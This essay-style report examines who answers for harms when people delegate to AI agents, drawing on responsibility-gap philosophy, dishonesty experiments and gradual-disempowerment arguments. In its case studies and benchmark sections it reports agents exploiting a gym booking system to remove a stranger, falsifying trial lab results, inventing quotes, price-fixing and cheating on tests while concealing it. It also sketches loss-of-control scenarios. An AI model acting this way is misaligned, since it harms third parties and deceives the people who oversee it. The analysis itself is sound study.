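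Peter Königs argued in 2022 that those who worry about responsibility gaps have not made clear when the gaps arise or why they matter. He rejected two main reasons for concern, the gaps' consequences and Sparrow's claim about just war. If the worry is that companies will be careless, the law can make them pay whether or not they deserve blame. If the worry is about respect for the dead, consider a war in which human soldiers would wrongly kill 100 civilians and robots would kill 10. Using human soldiers so that there is somebody to blame would mean 90 more deaths, and it is hard to believe that those 90 people would have wanted that.

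Sparrow could reply that respect doesn't depend on the number of deaths, and that an army that can't say who decided to kill someone has treated that person like vermin. Compensation also doesn't satisfy many victims' desire to see someone punished. Danaher describes a "retribution gap", in which people strongly want to punish somebody for what a robot did but nobody is a suitable target. They may then punish whoever is available.

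Santoni de Sio (2021), writing with Giulio Mecacci, argues that there are four different gaps. Imagine that a public office uses software to reject claims for housing benefit:

- **Culpability:** nobody deserves blame for a wrongful rejection.
- **Moral accountability:** the caseworker can't explain the decision to the claimant, or even to herself.
- **Public accountability:** the office can't explain its decisions to citizens or to parliament.
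- **Active responsibility:** the people who build, buy and use the software don't know what they should do to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to do it.

Matthias was mainly concerned with culpability. The division weakens the argument that compensation is enough, because the office could pay every wronged claimant promptly and still be unable to explain any of its rejections. It also means an office can improve matters without finding someone to blame, for instance by training caseworkers and recording the reasons for each decision.

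Danaher argued in 2022 that we should welcome some responsibility gaps. Some choices are tragic, because every option wrongs somebody. A doctor with one free intensive-care bed and two dying patients may be troubled by the decision for years. Leaving such choices to a machine could spare people that burden, but only if we accept that nobody is to blame. The argument is more convincing for the choice between two patients than for the rule the machine follows. Somebody has to decide whether the rule favours the younger patient or the one who arrived first, and a hospital can't hand over that decision just by installing software. The argument also covers only tragic choices, so it doesn't justify a responsibility gap when a machine does avoidable harm.

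### Blaming the nearest person

Blame can fall on someone other than the person responsible. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology and its makers at the expense of the nearest human.

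One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had disrupted the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots made serious mistakes in handling the aircraft. But they had to take over suddenly from a system that normally did most of the flying, a situation Lisanne Bainbridge had warned about in 1983. Blaming only the pilots would leave out the people who designed their job.

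Contracts can also make people responsible for decisions they have little control over. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that a large AI provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a clause may decide who pays, but it doesn't give customers any more control over the model. Similarly, a developer who has to approve hundreds of commands a day has no realistic chance of reading each one, but her employer can later produce a record of her approval.

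A person who takes the blame for a machine is not always in a crumple zone. That depends on how much the person could realistically have noticed and done in the time available. A driver who watches a film while the car repeatedly warns him to take the wheel, for example, could easily have prevented a crash.

### Hiding behind a process

Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham introduced the term "agency laundering" in 2019. People launder their agency when they obscure their responsibility for a decision they control by handing part of it to a process they present as neutral or reliable. A landlord who wants fewer tenants with children could buy software that scores applicants, choose a setting that penalises large households, and tell rejected families that "the system" had decided. Laundering protects the person who delegated the decision, whereas the crumple zone usually protects people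 further from the accident than the operator, who takes the blame.

In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. This was wrong, and the airline refused to pay. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* reports that Air Canada argued before a tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own words. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay because the chatbot was part of its website. The argument failed because the airline's role was so obvious. A tenant rejected by an automated system would find it much harder to discover what the landlord had done.

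People can hand an awkward choice to a process without evading responsibility for it. A school that publicly announces a lottery for its last ten places has taken responsibility for using one, and parents know whom to ask about it.

Some people oppose making AI systems legally responsible because it would let humans escape responsibility. Waltermann, a legal scholar at Maastricht University, considers this a misconception. Blame isn't a fixed quantity. If two people push a stranger's car off a cliff, each is fully to blame, and a third person joining in wouldn't reduce the blame on either. But companies could still exploit a widespread belief that blaming a machine excuses its owner, whether or not the belief is true.

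### The gym waiting list

In 2026, an AI agent used by Andrew Bird, who works in the AI industry in Melbourne, removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list. To get a place in a popular Pilates class, Bird had used OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets an AI model carry out tasks for its user, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. According to A1.ro's *Un agent AI a spart sistemul unei săli de sport*, a Romanian news report that draws on the BBC, he had already used the program to manage his email and calendar and to book restaurants.

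The agent told Bird that it had found a way to get him into classes months earlier than the gym allowed. Accounts differ on whether it had already made the bookings; Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* reports that it offered him the option. Bird was also fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked the agent whether it could move him up. *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the agent tested whether it could cancel other people's reservations, removed the person in first place, and told Bird that he was now third. When he told it to reverse this, it replied that it couldn't. He then had it draft an email to warn the software's supplier.

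The accounts of responsibility give different answers about who should answer for the removal:

| Account | Who is answerable |
|---|---|
| Matthias | Nobody for the removal itself, though perhaps the developers for giving too little warning |
| Sparrow | Nobody, if the agent acted on ends of its own |
| Nyholm | The user, who set the goal and could stop the agent, and the developers, who can update it |
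| Hilbert | Everyone whose choices contributed to a foreseeable harm: the developers, the user and perhaps the booking software's supplier |
| Tigard | Whoever can explain the removal and put it right |
| Elish | More people than the user, who is merely the nearest human |
| Rubel, Castro and Pham | Anyone with power over the outcome who uses the agent to obscure their own part in it |

Bird's responsibility depends largely on what he had reason to expect. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (2026) asks how he could have been more careful, since nobody thinks to request a booking "without hacking anything". This is a good defence of his first request, but a weaker one of his question about the waiting list, because by then the agent had told him that it could get round the gym's rules. He had reason to word that question more carefully, and could have asked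 the agent to report what was possible without changing anything.

Bird therefore seems slightly careless, but he didn't decide to push anybody out of the queue. That difference may be decisive in law. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* identifies three Australian offences that might apply, all of which require proof that the person knew the access or change was unauthorised. Bird said he didn't beat himself up about it but took it as a warning to use the agent responsibly, which is a proportionate reaction to the loss of a place on a Pilates waiting list.

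The developers had more power to prevent this kind of harm. The AI Incident Database's *Andrew Bird* page, which dates the incident to 30 April, lists both Anthropic and OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, as developers. Neither could have foreseen this particular removal, but both could foresee that an agent might affect people other than its user, and could try to make it ask first. OpenClaw's openness makes responsibility harder to assign, because anyone can download and alter the program, but its developers still choose how it behaves by default. On Hilbert's approach, both bear some responsibility unless they took reasonable precautions.

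The booking software did not check that the person cancelling a reservation had made it. This flaw doesn't excuse anyone who exploits it, but a business that manages other people's reservations has a duty to protect them. The software's supplier is more at fault for this than the gym, which probably could not inspect the code. Once Bird's warning arrived, the supplier knew about the flaw and had a much clearer duty to fix it.

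There is little sign of a responsibility gap here. Several people each had some control and some reason to expect trouble, and dividing the blame among them is harder than finding somebody to blame. A small culpability gap may remain, because their combined carelessness doesn't amount to deliberately taking somebody's place. Königs could reasonably ask why that matters when the harm was so slight. Danaher's case for welcoming gaps doesn't apply, since nobody faced a tragic choice.

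The accountability gap is more serious. IBTimes UK found nothing to suggest that anyone told the removed member what had happened. The agent could not put them back on the list, but the gym's staff presumably could have if Bird had called. Whoever was to blame, only Bird both knew about the removal and had a reason to put it right. He doesn't seem to have laundered his agency, because he described the incident publicly and reported the flaw. Keeping quiet, taking the place and later blaming the AI would have come closer.

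The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's cybersecurity agency, responded the day after the story broke in August. ASD (2026) advised people to use agents only for low-risk tasks, restrict their access, and approve their actions, especially those that could affect others. It advised software makers to look for vulnerabilities and verify users' identities. The advice assigns duties before blame has been settled. But booking a gym class looks like a low-risk task, so only the advice about access and approval would have helped the removed member. If governments rely mainly on approval by users, they also risk leaving users to take the blame for failures they had little control over.

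People who delegate similar tasks now have less of an excuse than Bird had in April. After OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July, the law professor Ryan Calo made this point about AI companies, telling AFP that proving such incidents were foreseeable "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen" (The Straits Times, *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*).

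### When control goes step by step

People often hold someone responsible for an outcome they could no longer control because of a choice they made earlier. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but he chose to drink before driving. Gradual delegation makes that earlier choice harder to find. Bird delegated his email, calendar and restaurant bookings before he delegated the gym, and none of these steps looks like the moment when he gave up control. His earlier experience may even have misled him, because an agent can book a hundred restaurant tables without once being able to help its user by removing a stranger.

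Small risks can also add up without anyone accepting the total. Suppose a user gives an agent ten permissions, one at a time, and each adds an independent 1% chance of serious harm over the next year. The chance that at least one leads to harm is 1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 9.6%. The user might reasonably accept each 1% risk, and could defend each decision if something went wrong, even though she would have refused a risk of almost 10% if she had faced it all at once.

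People who extend a machine's powers step by step may not be able to defend never having considered the steps together. A patient who takes several medicines should ask a pharmacist about the combination, even if each is safe alone. People who keep giving a machine new powers may likewise have a duty to review them from time to time, and they can be blamed for neglecting this duty even if no single step was careless. How much blame they deserve depends on whether they could have known all the powers the machine had. Knowing this is much easier for someone who granted every permission herself than for someone whose software gained new powers through updates.

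Even when users delegate gradually, the process may also involve clear, dated decisions by a company, such as Anthropic's decision to make automated checks the default in Claude Code. Responsibility for the loss of human control is then easier to trace through those decisions than through users' habits.

Long chains of machines create a different problem. In Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes a person assigning a task to an agent that divides it among thousands of other agents. No human can easily reconstruct afterwards who or what decided each part. The person still chose to assign the task and may be to blame for taking the risk, but nobody can give the victim the explanation that Sparrow thinks relatives deserve.

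Delegating in small steps can also make people more responsible, because it gives them time to learn. A manager who lets software place her 20 smallest orders for a month can find out what kinds of mistakes it makes before she lets it place the rest. If she then ignores those mistakes, she can't plead ignorance as easily as someone who handed over all 200 orders on the first day. But she learns this only if she checks the results, and people tend to check less as their trust grows.

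Sparrow expected human approval to disappear from warfare in a similar way. He argued that requiring an officer to approve every attack would avoid the problem he raised at first, but that faster battles would pressure armies to let machines choose their targets. Until then, the officer who approves the strikes is likely to remain the most visible person in the process, even if he has only a few seconds for each one. The shop manager could end up in the same position. Her job description may still make her responsible for stock years after she stopped placing orders. If the owner has since given her other work to fill the time she used to spend ordering, the rotten apples are at least partly the owner's fault.

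## How delegating changes the conduct of the person who delegates

Experiments can help to show whether people feel responsible for what a machine does on their behalf, and whether they behave worse when it acts for them. Whether they are in fact responsible is a question for philosophers and courts. Suppose a shop manager tells an AI agent to sell last week's apples by Friday, and it relabels them as fresh. She might never have changed the labels herself or asked an employee to do it, but with the agent she gets the money without having done either.

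### Cheating with a die

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people according to the die rolls they reported. Each participant saw the same ten rolls on a screen and, for each roll, earned the number they reported in cents. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who always reported a 6 earned 60. The stakes were tiny, but cheating in this kind of game predicts real misconduct, such as dodging fares on public transport.

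In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program in one of three ways.

| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered each roll | About 95% |
| A program that followed rules | Stated which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
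| A program that learned from examples | Chose one of three sets of earlier reports: honest, sometimes inflated, or always 6 | About 50% |
| A program that pursued a goal | Set a seven-step dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study, with 801 people, let participants choose whether to delegate, and the rates were almost the same among those who did. About half delegated in every case, although Köbis and colleagues had expected more to do so when they could give vague instructions. Many participants cheated when they had a way to, but they don't seem to have delegated in order to cheat.

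Köbis and colleagues attribute these results to people's discomfort at appearing dishonest to themselves or to others. A participant who writes rules has to state the lie, for example by telling the program to report a 6 whenever the die shows a 1. A participant who turns the dial towards profit doesn't have to mention misreporting, because the program works out which rolls to change. People who launder their agency hide their part in a decision from others, and a dial may also help them hide it from themselves.

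Deniability fits the differences between the three programs, but the researchers inferred it from what people chose, and they found no clear pattern when they asked participants about their moral emotions. Deniability also does not explain why honesty fell from 95% to 75% among people who wrote explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected. Perhaps writing a dishonest rule once is easier than telling a new lie at every roll.

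Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have been "honest" about 14% of the time, close to the 15% figure. The results were similar when the researchers relabelled the ends "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit", which makes it less likely that the original labels confused people. But some participants may have seen a middle setting as a reasonable compromise. If the steps were evenly spaced, moving one step away from accuracy would have added only about 4 cents. The dial therefore probably attracted many people who were willing to cheat a little, as well as some who wanted all 60 cents.

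### Asking a person and asking a machine

Most people now instruct AI systems in ordinary language, much as they would a colleague. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for both a human and an AI model to report the rolls. By their own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, similar to the rate among people who wrote rules. The participants did not ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked humans.

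A fourth study found a small difference between delegating to humans and delegating to machines. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare their income, knowing that a 35% tax on it would go to the Red Cross. On average, they intended human agents to declare 85.0% of their income and machines to declare 82.9%.

Human and AI agents differed much more in their responses than in the instructions they received. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of requests to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money. AI models carried out about 60% of such requests in the tax task and 95% in the die-roll task. An employee who refuses to relabel old apples protects the customers and may make the manager reconsider, and both effects are lost if a machine complies instead.

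Köbis and colleagues added warnings to the models' instructions. Three of the four models still cheated most of the time after a general reminder about fairness and integrity. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's message, worked best. Such bans are hard to use widely because somebody has to anticipate each form of cheating.

### What newer models do

These experiments used GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all of which are now old. Newer models refuse more often when the request is openly wrong. *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) tested how 16 models released between 2024 and 2026 responded to requests for help with scientific misconduct. In most cases, a company's newer models refused more often than its older ones. But refusals depended heavily on wording. On average, the models refused 79.4% of the most overt requests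 and only 28.3% of the most covert ones. A researcher who asks for invented data is therefore much more likely to be refused than one who asks for help strengthening a story by playing down awkward results.

Sometimes the user only sets a target, as with the dial, without asking for anything wrong. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, gave models 40 simulated jobs in which breaking a rule made it easier to reach a performance target. In one, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. One model changed the laboratory results of 25 others, calling the original results data entry errors. Rule-breaking ranged from none of the runs for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, with GPT-5.5 at 21.2%. Many models broke rules even when the instructions mentioned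 the target but didn't tell them to reach it.

An AI agent's good behaviour in one test doesn't guarantee good behaviour in another. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes and joined price-fixing schemes in a business simulation run by Andon Labs. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts at coding tasks that contained a faulty test. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 103 of 120 attempts and clearly explained the problem to the user in only 19 of those, although it had never chosen the shortcut in 200 written dilemmas. A manager who asks an agent beforehand whether it would cheat may therefore learn little about what it will do.

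None of these tests repeats the die-roll game, so they don't show how today's models would respond to the same instructions. But they do suggest that the protection is weakest where it is most needed. Participants cheated most when they could set a goal without telling the machine to cheat, and many newer models still do wrong to reach a goal, or help with wrongdoing when a user words the request discreetly.

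### When delegating makes people more cooperative

Delegating can also improve people's conduct. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which groups of six played a game that resembles the problem of paying to prevent climate change. Each player started with 40 units of money and contributed 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group contributed at least 120 in total, everyone kept what they had left. If it didn't, there was a 90% chance that everyone would lose it.

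If everyone gives 2 units a round, the group reaches its target exactly and each player keeps 20. A player who gives nothing keeps all 40 if the others make up the difference. But if the group fails, that player has a one in ten chance of keeping the 40, and so keeps 4 units on average. Players therefore have a reason to contribute and a reason to wait and see whether others will.

Some participants played for themselves. Others chose one of five simple programs to play for them, such as one that always gave 2 units or one that gave only if the others had given enough in the previous round. A third set configured their own programs. Those who delegated made a single decision before the game and could not change it.

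| Who played | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|
| People | 8 of 12 (66.7%) |
| Programs that people chose | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| Programs that people configured | 7 of 8 (87.5%) |

With so few groups, this difference could easily be due to chance. Two more successes among the human groups would have raised their rate to 83%. The participants' choices are additional evidence, since they picked the non-contributing program less often than a model based on earlier human play had predicted. But payoffs also varied more when people delegated, so some bore more of the cost than others.

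Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that the programs worked as commitment devices. A person who plays each round may start generously, then hold back after seeing somebody else give nothing, whereas a program follows the plan it was given. They also describe earlier experiments by de Melo and colleagues, in which people behaved more fairly when they programmed a machine to act for them. People behaved just as fairly when they wrote down in advance what they would do in every situation, without any mention of programming. This suggests that planning ahead made people fairer, and that programming a machine was just one way to plan ahead.

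Advance commitment can't fully explain the contrast with the die-roll game, because people who set the dial also decided in advance. In the collective game, players did better if the group succeeded, and a good plan protected them from temptation and their own anger later on. In the die-roll game, cheating was always profitable, and the temptation came when people gave the instructions, so deciding in advance didn't protect them from it. The dial also left the details of the cheating to the program, whereas each program in the collective game had a simple rule for how much to contribute.

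The collective game also gave people a new way to shift blame. In another version, three people played with three programs. In the groups that failed, the programs contributed slightly more than the people did, yet 80% of the people believed that humans had contributed more.

People behave similarly when they delegate to other people. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite a study by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people who could appoint someone to decide how much to donate tended to choose whoever would give least. Köbis and colleagues let participants pick an agent based on its past die-roll reports. Participants preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a completely dishonest one if it was a machine.

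### Feeling in control

Psychologists have also studied whether people feel that they caused what a machine did. They call this feeling the sense of agency and measure it by asking people directly or by having them estimate the time between an action and its effect. People tend to perceive that gap as shorter when they acted voluntarily. Many researchers treat this effect, called intentional binding, as an indirect sign of feeling in control.

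*Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) reports a flight simulator experiment in which thirteen people with no particular expertise in controlling an aircraft had to avoid other planes. At the lowest level of automation, they chose a new heading, set it with a wheel and pressed a button to engage it. At the second level the computer chose the heading, at the third it also set it, and at the fourth it did everything. With each increase in automation, participants gave lower ratings of how far they had caused the manoeuvre, and the gap between the action and its effect seemed longer. Both changes began while participants were still pressing the button, which suggests that the feeling of control comes partly from choosing what to do, as well as from doing it.

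These participants did contribute less as automation increased, so their ratings were reasonable. The experiment didn't test whether they became less careful or felt less moral responsibility.

In October 2026, Didion, Garaialde and Coyle reported in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* that the two measures can give different results. In their second experiment, 47 people instructed a computer to move a game character left or right to collect points. They either chose the direction with an arrow key or pressed the space bar to have the computer choose at random. The computer then announced the direction aloud before the character moved. Participants' time estimates showed binding for the announcement but not for the movement, whichever key they had pressed. But when asked directly, they mostly said they had caused the movement if they had chosen its direction,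 and mostly denied it if the computer had chosen.

This resembles the difference between rules and goals in the die-roll game, because people accepted an outcome as their own when they had specified it. The comparison is limited because people who pressed the space bar could not influence the direction, whereas people who turned the dial towards profit knew roughly what they would get. Moving the character also harmed nobody.

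Intentional binding is a doubtful measure of responsibility. Dewey and Knoblich (2014), in *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?*, tested 78 people and found that binding did not correlate with their ratings of control or with another indirect measure, based on how loud a self-triggered tone seems. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding a psychophysiological study* cites research suggesting that binding reflects people's perception of cause and effect, not their intentions. Direct ratings are easier to interpret, but people can be wrong about their control. Didion and colleagues mention gamblers who bet more when they start the bet themselves, although the odds are the same.

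Studies of everyday machines have mixed results. *Responsible Automation* (2024) compared a robot vacuum cleaner with a manual one in an experiment with 57 people. People felt less competent with the robot and saw it as more of an agent, and both perceptions helped to explain how responsible they felt for the result. In Fu, Antone and colleagues' *Large Language Model Use Impact Locus of Control* (2025), 462 people wrote with an AI. Those with jobs relied on it more but came to feel more in control of what happened to them, while those without jobs tended to feel less in control. How people experience using AI may therefore depend on their circumstances as well as on the system.

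Feeling responsible may not be enough to change what people do. *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that drivers who trusted a self-driving system more were less aware of what was happening around them. They generally accepted responsibility for the car, but their sense of agency had no significant effect on whether they intended to take back control in an emergency.

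These findings support parts, but not all, of the explanation that automation makes people feel less in control, so they feel less responsible and behave worse. Berberian and colleagues measured feelings of control but not conduct. Köbis and colleagues did measure how people behaved, but the feelings participants reported did not explain it.

### Which features of delegation matter

How people give instructions seems to affect their honesty more than whether a person or a machine receives them. Responsibility is weakest when someone profits from an outcome, states only a goal and leaves the method to an agent that rarely refuses. The manager who wants to sell her old apples is in this position if she asks only for sales by Friday. If she instead told the agent to sell them at a discount with the true date on the label, she would have to decide what she is willing to do, and would find it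 harder to claim later that she hadn't considered the labels. The instruction may also restrain the agent, since explicit bans in the user's message worked best on the models Köbis and colleagues tested.

People can't list every unacceptable method in advance, but they can usually name the few that would tempt them most. Being explicit about methods also makes it easier for others to hold them to account. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), observers read about a user who told an AI to make money by hacking bank accounts. They judged the user to be more of a cause than the AI that did the hacking.

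Letting people choose to do the task themselves may also help. After both doing the task and delegating it, 74% of participants in the third and fourth studies by Köbis and colleagues said they would rather do it themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated. Most participants in the collective game also preferred to play for themselves, even though groups that delegated had succeeded more often. Making delegation optional could therefore reduce cheating in tasks like those Köbis and colleagues studied, but it could also reduce cooperation in collective games.

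Gradual delegation tends to make instructions vaguer. A manager who starts by writing every order may later write rules for the software, and eventually give it only a profit target. These steps resemble the conditions of the die-roll game, in which honesty fell from 95% to 15%. But the game compared different people at one time, so it doesn't show that a person becomes less honest as she delegates more. A manager who has dealt with her customers for years may also have stronger reasons to be honest than a participant playing for 60 cents.

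Even if each person's honesty stays the same, the total amount of cheating could grow. Köbis and colleagues point out that people will delegate more often as it becomes cheaper and easier, so the number of dishonest requests would rise even if their share stayed constant. They add that machines may leave more evidence than human agents do, which could discourage some people from asking a machine to cheat, though this would depend on somebody reading the records.

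## Whether many small delegations add up to a loss of collective control

Some writers fear that people could lose control of their institutions through many small handovers that nobody expected to amount to much.

The worry that many small delegations add up to a loss of control is older than computers. In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a professor warns that people are becoming the servants of their machines by steps too small to notice. His country fights a civil war over machinery and destroys every invention of the previous 271 years. The mathematician Norbert Wiener argued in *Science* in 1960 that people may be unable to correct a machine that works much faster than they do, because it could finish before they understood what it was doing. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner described "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their goals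 to fit the means they already have. A shop does this if it accepts whatever amount of waste its ordering software produces.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to modern AI in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They hypothesize that humanity could lose influence over its institutions through many small transfers to AI, without any machine or group of people seizing power. They think the loss could become permanent and might end in human extinction.

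### The argument in five premises

The argument rests on five claims:

1. Each delegation is reasonable by itself, because the machine is cheaper, faster or better at the task.
2. Competition punishes people and organisations that refuse to delegate.
3. Economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they needed people.
4. Delegations support one another, so people who lose influence in one area find it harder to defend their influence in others.
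5. The longer a delegation lasts, the more it costs to undo.

Delegation would continue because machines are useful and competition encourages their use. This would matter because people would be needed less and less. Even if nobody is careless or malicious, people might fail to stop it because the delegations are linked and become harder to reverse over time.

The least familiar claim is that institutions work for people partly because they need them. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways in which people keep institutions working for them. People do it deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also do it without intending to, because a company without workers or an army without soldiers can't do anything. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to overlook, since nobody has ever seen a society without it.

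### The economy, culture and the state

Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the US economy, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. Companies make coffee for people because people have money, and most people have money because they work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks. A calculator does the arithmetic, but a person has to know which sum to do. If AI can both do the tasks and decide which ones to do, wages could shrink, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

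Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people live comfortably on investments or state payments but direct less and less of the economy. In a harsher one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities. The share of income going to workers has been stable, so it gives no evidence of either outcome, but it might not fall until late in the process. The paper includes a simplified model in which wages rise at first and then collapse shortly before machines can do everything.

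Culture has depended on people too, because ideas need people to spread them. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. If AI systems write, recommend and discuss most of what circulates, a destructive idea could last much longer. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of "Sydney", a moody, sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in models from other companies.

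Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno worry about a related loop that passes through people. Developers can filter machine-written text out of their training data, but they can't recover what people would have thought and written if they had never consulted a chatbot. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite controlled studies in which generative AI improved the quality or novelty of one person's work but made different people's work more alike. They add that personalised systems, or users who ask in different ways, could weaken this effect.

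Governments have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues think this helps explain why states built schools and extended the vote. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and can more easily ignore them. Taxes on AI companies could have the same effect. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse an order to fire on a crowd, a check that would disappear if machines replaced them. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to suggest and draft laws and to explain existing ones.

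Institutions serve people partly because they need them, but laws, elections and moral beliefs can evidently also protect people whom the economy doesn't need. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, even though oil revenue makes the state less dependent on its people. But most pensioners have working relatives who also vote, and Norway still depends on human officials and soldiers. Nobody knows whether these protections would survive if a state needed none of its people.

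Measures that protect people in one area can weaken them in another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, it prevents poverty, but citizens come to depend on the state for their living just when the state no longer needs their taxes. Companies can also use their profits to influence laws and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. However, governments eventually restricted tobacco, partly because public opinion turned against it. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that influence between the economy, culture and the state can work for or against people, so losses in these areas could reinforce one another but won't necessarily do so.

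### If the machine always decides better

Krook (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in *When Autonomy Breaks*, while assuming an AI that always acts in people's best interests. He expects a tipping point when AI decides most things better than people do, so people who insist on deciding for themselves do worse. Institutions would then come to prefer the AI's decisions and resist human ones. In one of his examples, a self-driving car refuses to take someone to their best friend's birthday party because the weather is dangerous.

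Krook compares this future to a conservatorship, in which a court puts a person's finances and life choices under a guardian's control. The singer Britney Spears spent 13 years under one. She continued to tour the world while her father controlled her money, her work and her daily schedule.

In Krook's account, people reach the tipping point by delegating decisions because the machine is better at them. They then lose the ability to decide through lack of practice, which makes it hard to go back. Maintaining their skills would therefore not prevent the tipping point, but it would make the change easier to reverse.

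Krook moves too quickly from the claim that a machine decides better to the claim that it is illogical to decide for oneself. Raz's independence condition allows that a woman who knows software picks better husbands than she does can still sensibly choose her own. Krook also holds that no reward can make up for lost autonomy, which is hard to believe of every decision. He cites insurance data in which Waymo's driverless cars led to 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers, and many people would happily give up driving for that reduction.

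Gradual delegation also differs in an important way from Spears's conservatorship, which a court imposed and then ended after she told a judge that she wanted her life back. People who delegate one decision at a time keep the legal right to stop, which Spears lacked, but they may never notice that they want to.

### Two firms and human review

Whether competition forces firms to delegate depends on who pays for the machines' mistakes. Suppose that two insurers each use software to assess claims and have people review every rejection. Each firm would earn £12 million a year before the following costs and gains:

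- Review costs a firm £2 million.
- If only one firm drops review, it can lower its prices and take £3 million of business from the other.
- Wrongful rejections make the public distrust all insurers, so each firm that drops review costs both firms £4 million.

The table shows what the firms earn, in millions of pounds. In the last column, a court makes each firm pay for the full £8 million of harm its own mistakes cause.

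| What the firms do | Both firms suffer from either firm's mistakes | Each firm pays for its own mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep review | 10 each | 10 each |
| One drops review | 11 for that firm, 3 for the other | 7 for that firm, 7 for the other |
| Both drop review | 4 each | 4 each |

When both firms suffer from either firm's mistakes, each does better by dropping review, whatever the other does. It earns 11 instead of 10 if the other keeps review, and 4 instead of 3 if the other drops it. Both therefore drop review and earn 4 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had kept it. If the software is the same but each firm pays for its own mistakes, keeping review is always better, because the firm earns 10 instead of 7, or 7 instead of 4.

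Dropping review can also be good for everyone. If the software were so accurate that each firm's mistakes cost it and the other firm only £0.5 million apiece, each would earn £11 million if neither used review and £10 million if both did. Some human review is worth little, as Anthropic's test of approvals in Claude Code suggested, and competition that removes such review does no harm.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the general point that competitors can each act reasonably and still produce a less safe result for all of them. It adds that competition doesn't always have this effect, because liability, coordination and the value of reliable systems can change the incentives.

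Liability is a good answer to the claim that competition makes the loss of human control inevitable, but it works only if lawmakers pass the rule and courts enforce it. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from AI to use their money to weaken such rules. States also compete, and one that restricts AI may fall behind others that don't. In the worst case, the countries whose people have the least influence would become the most powerful.

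### When going back no longer pays

A town council might let software decide housing claims and later dislike the results. Taking the decisions back would bring a benefit worth £2 million. At first, it would cost £400,000 for hiring and training, but the cost would double every year as experienced caseworkers left and other departments built their own systems around the software.

| Years after the handover | Cost of taking the decisions back | Net gain |
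|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 | 8 | 12 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 32 | −12 |

Going back stops paying after about two years and four months. The council could pass that point without ever deciding to make the arrangement permanent. After one year, it could postpone going back because the budget was tight, knowing that the move would still pay a year later. If it reviews its contracts only every three years, its first review comes too late for going back to pay.

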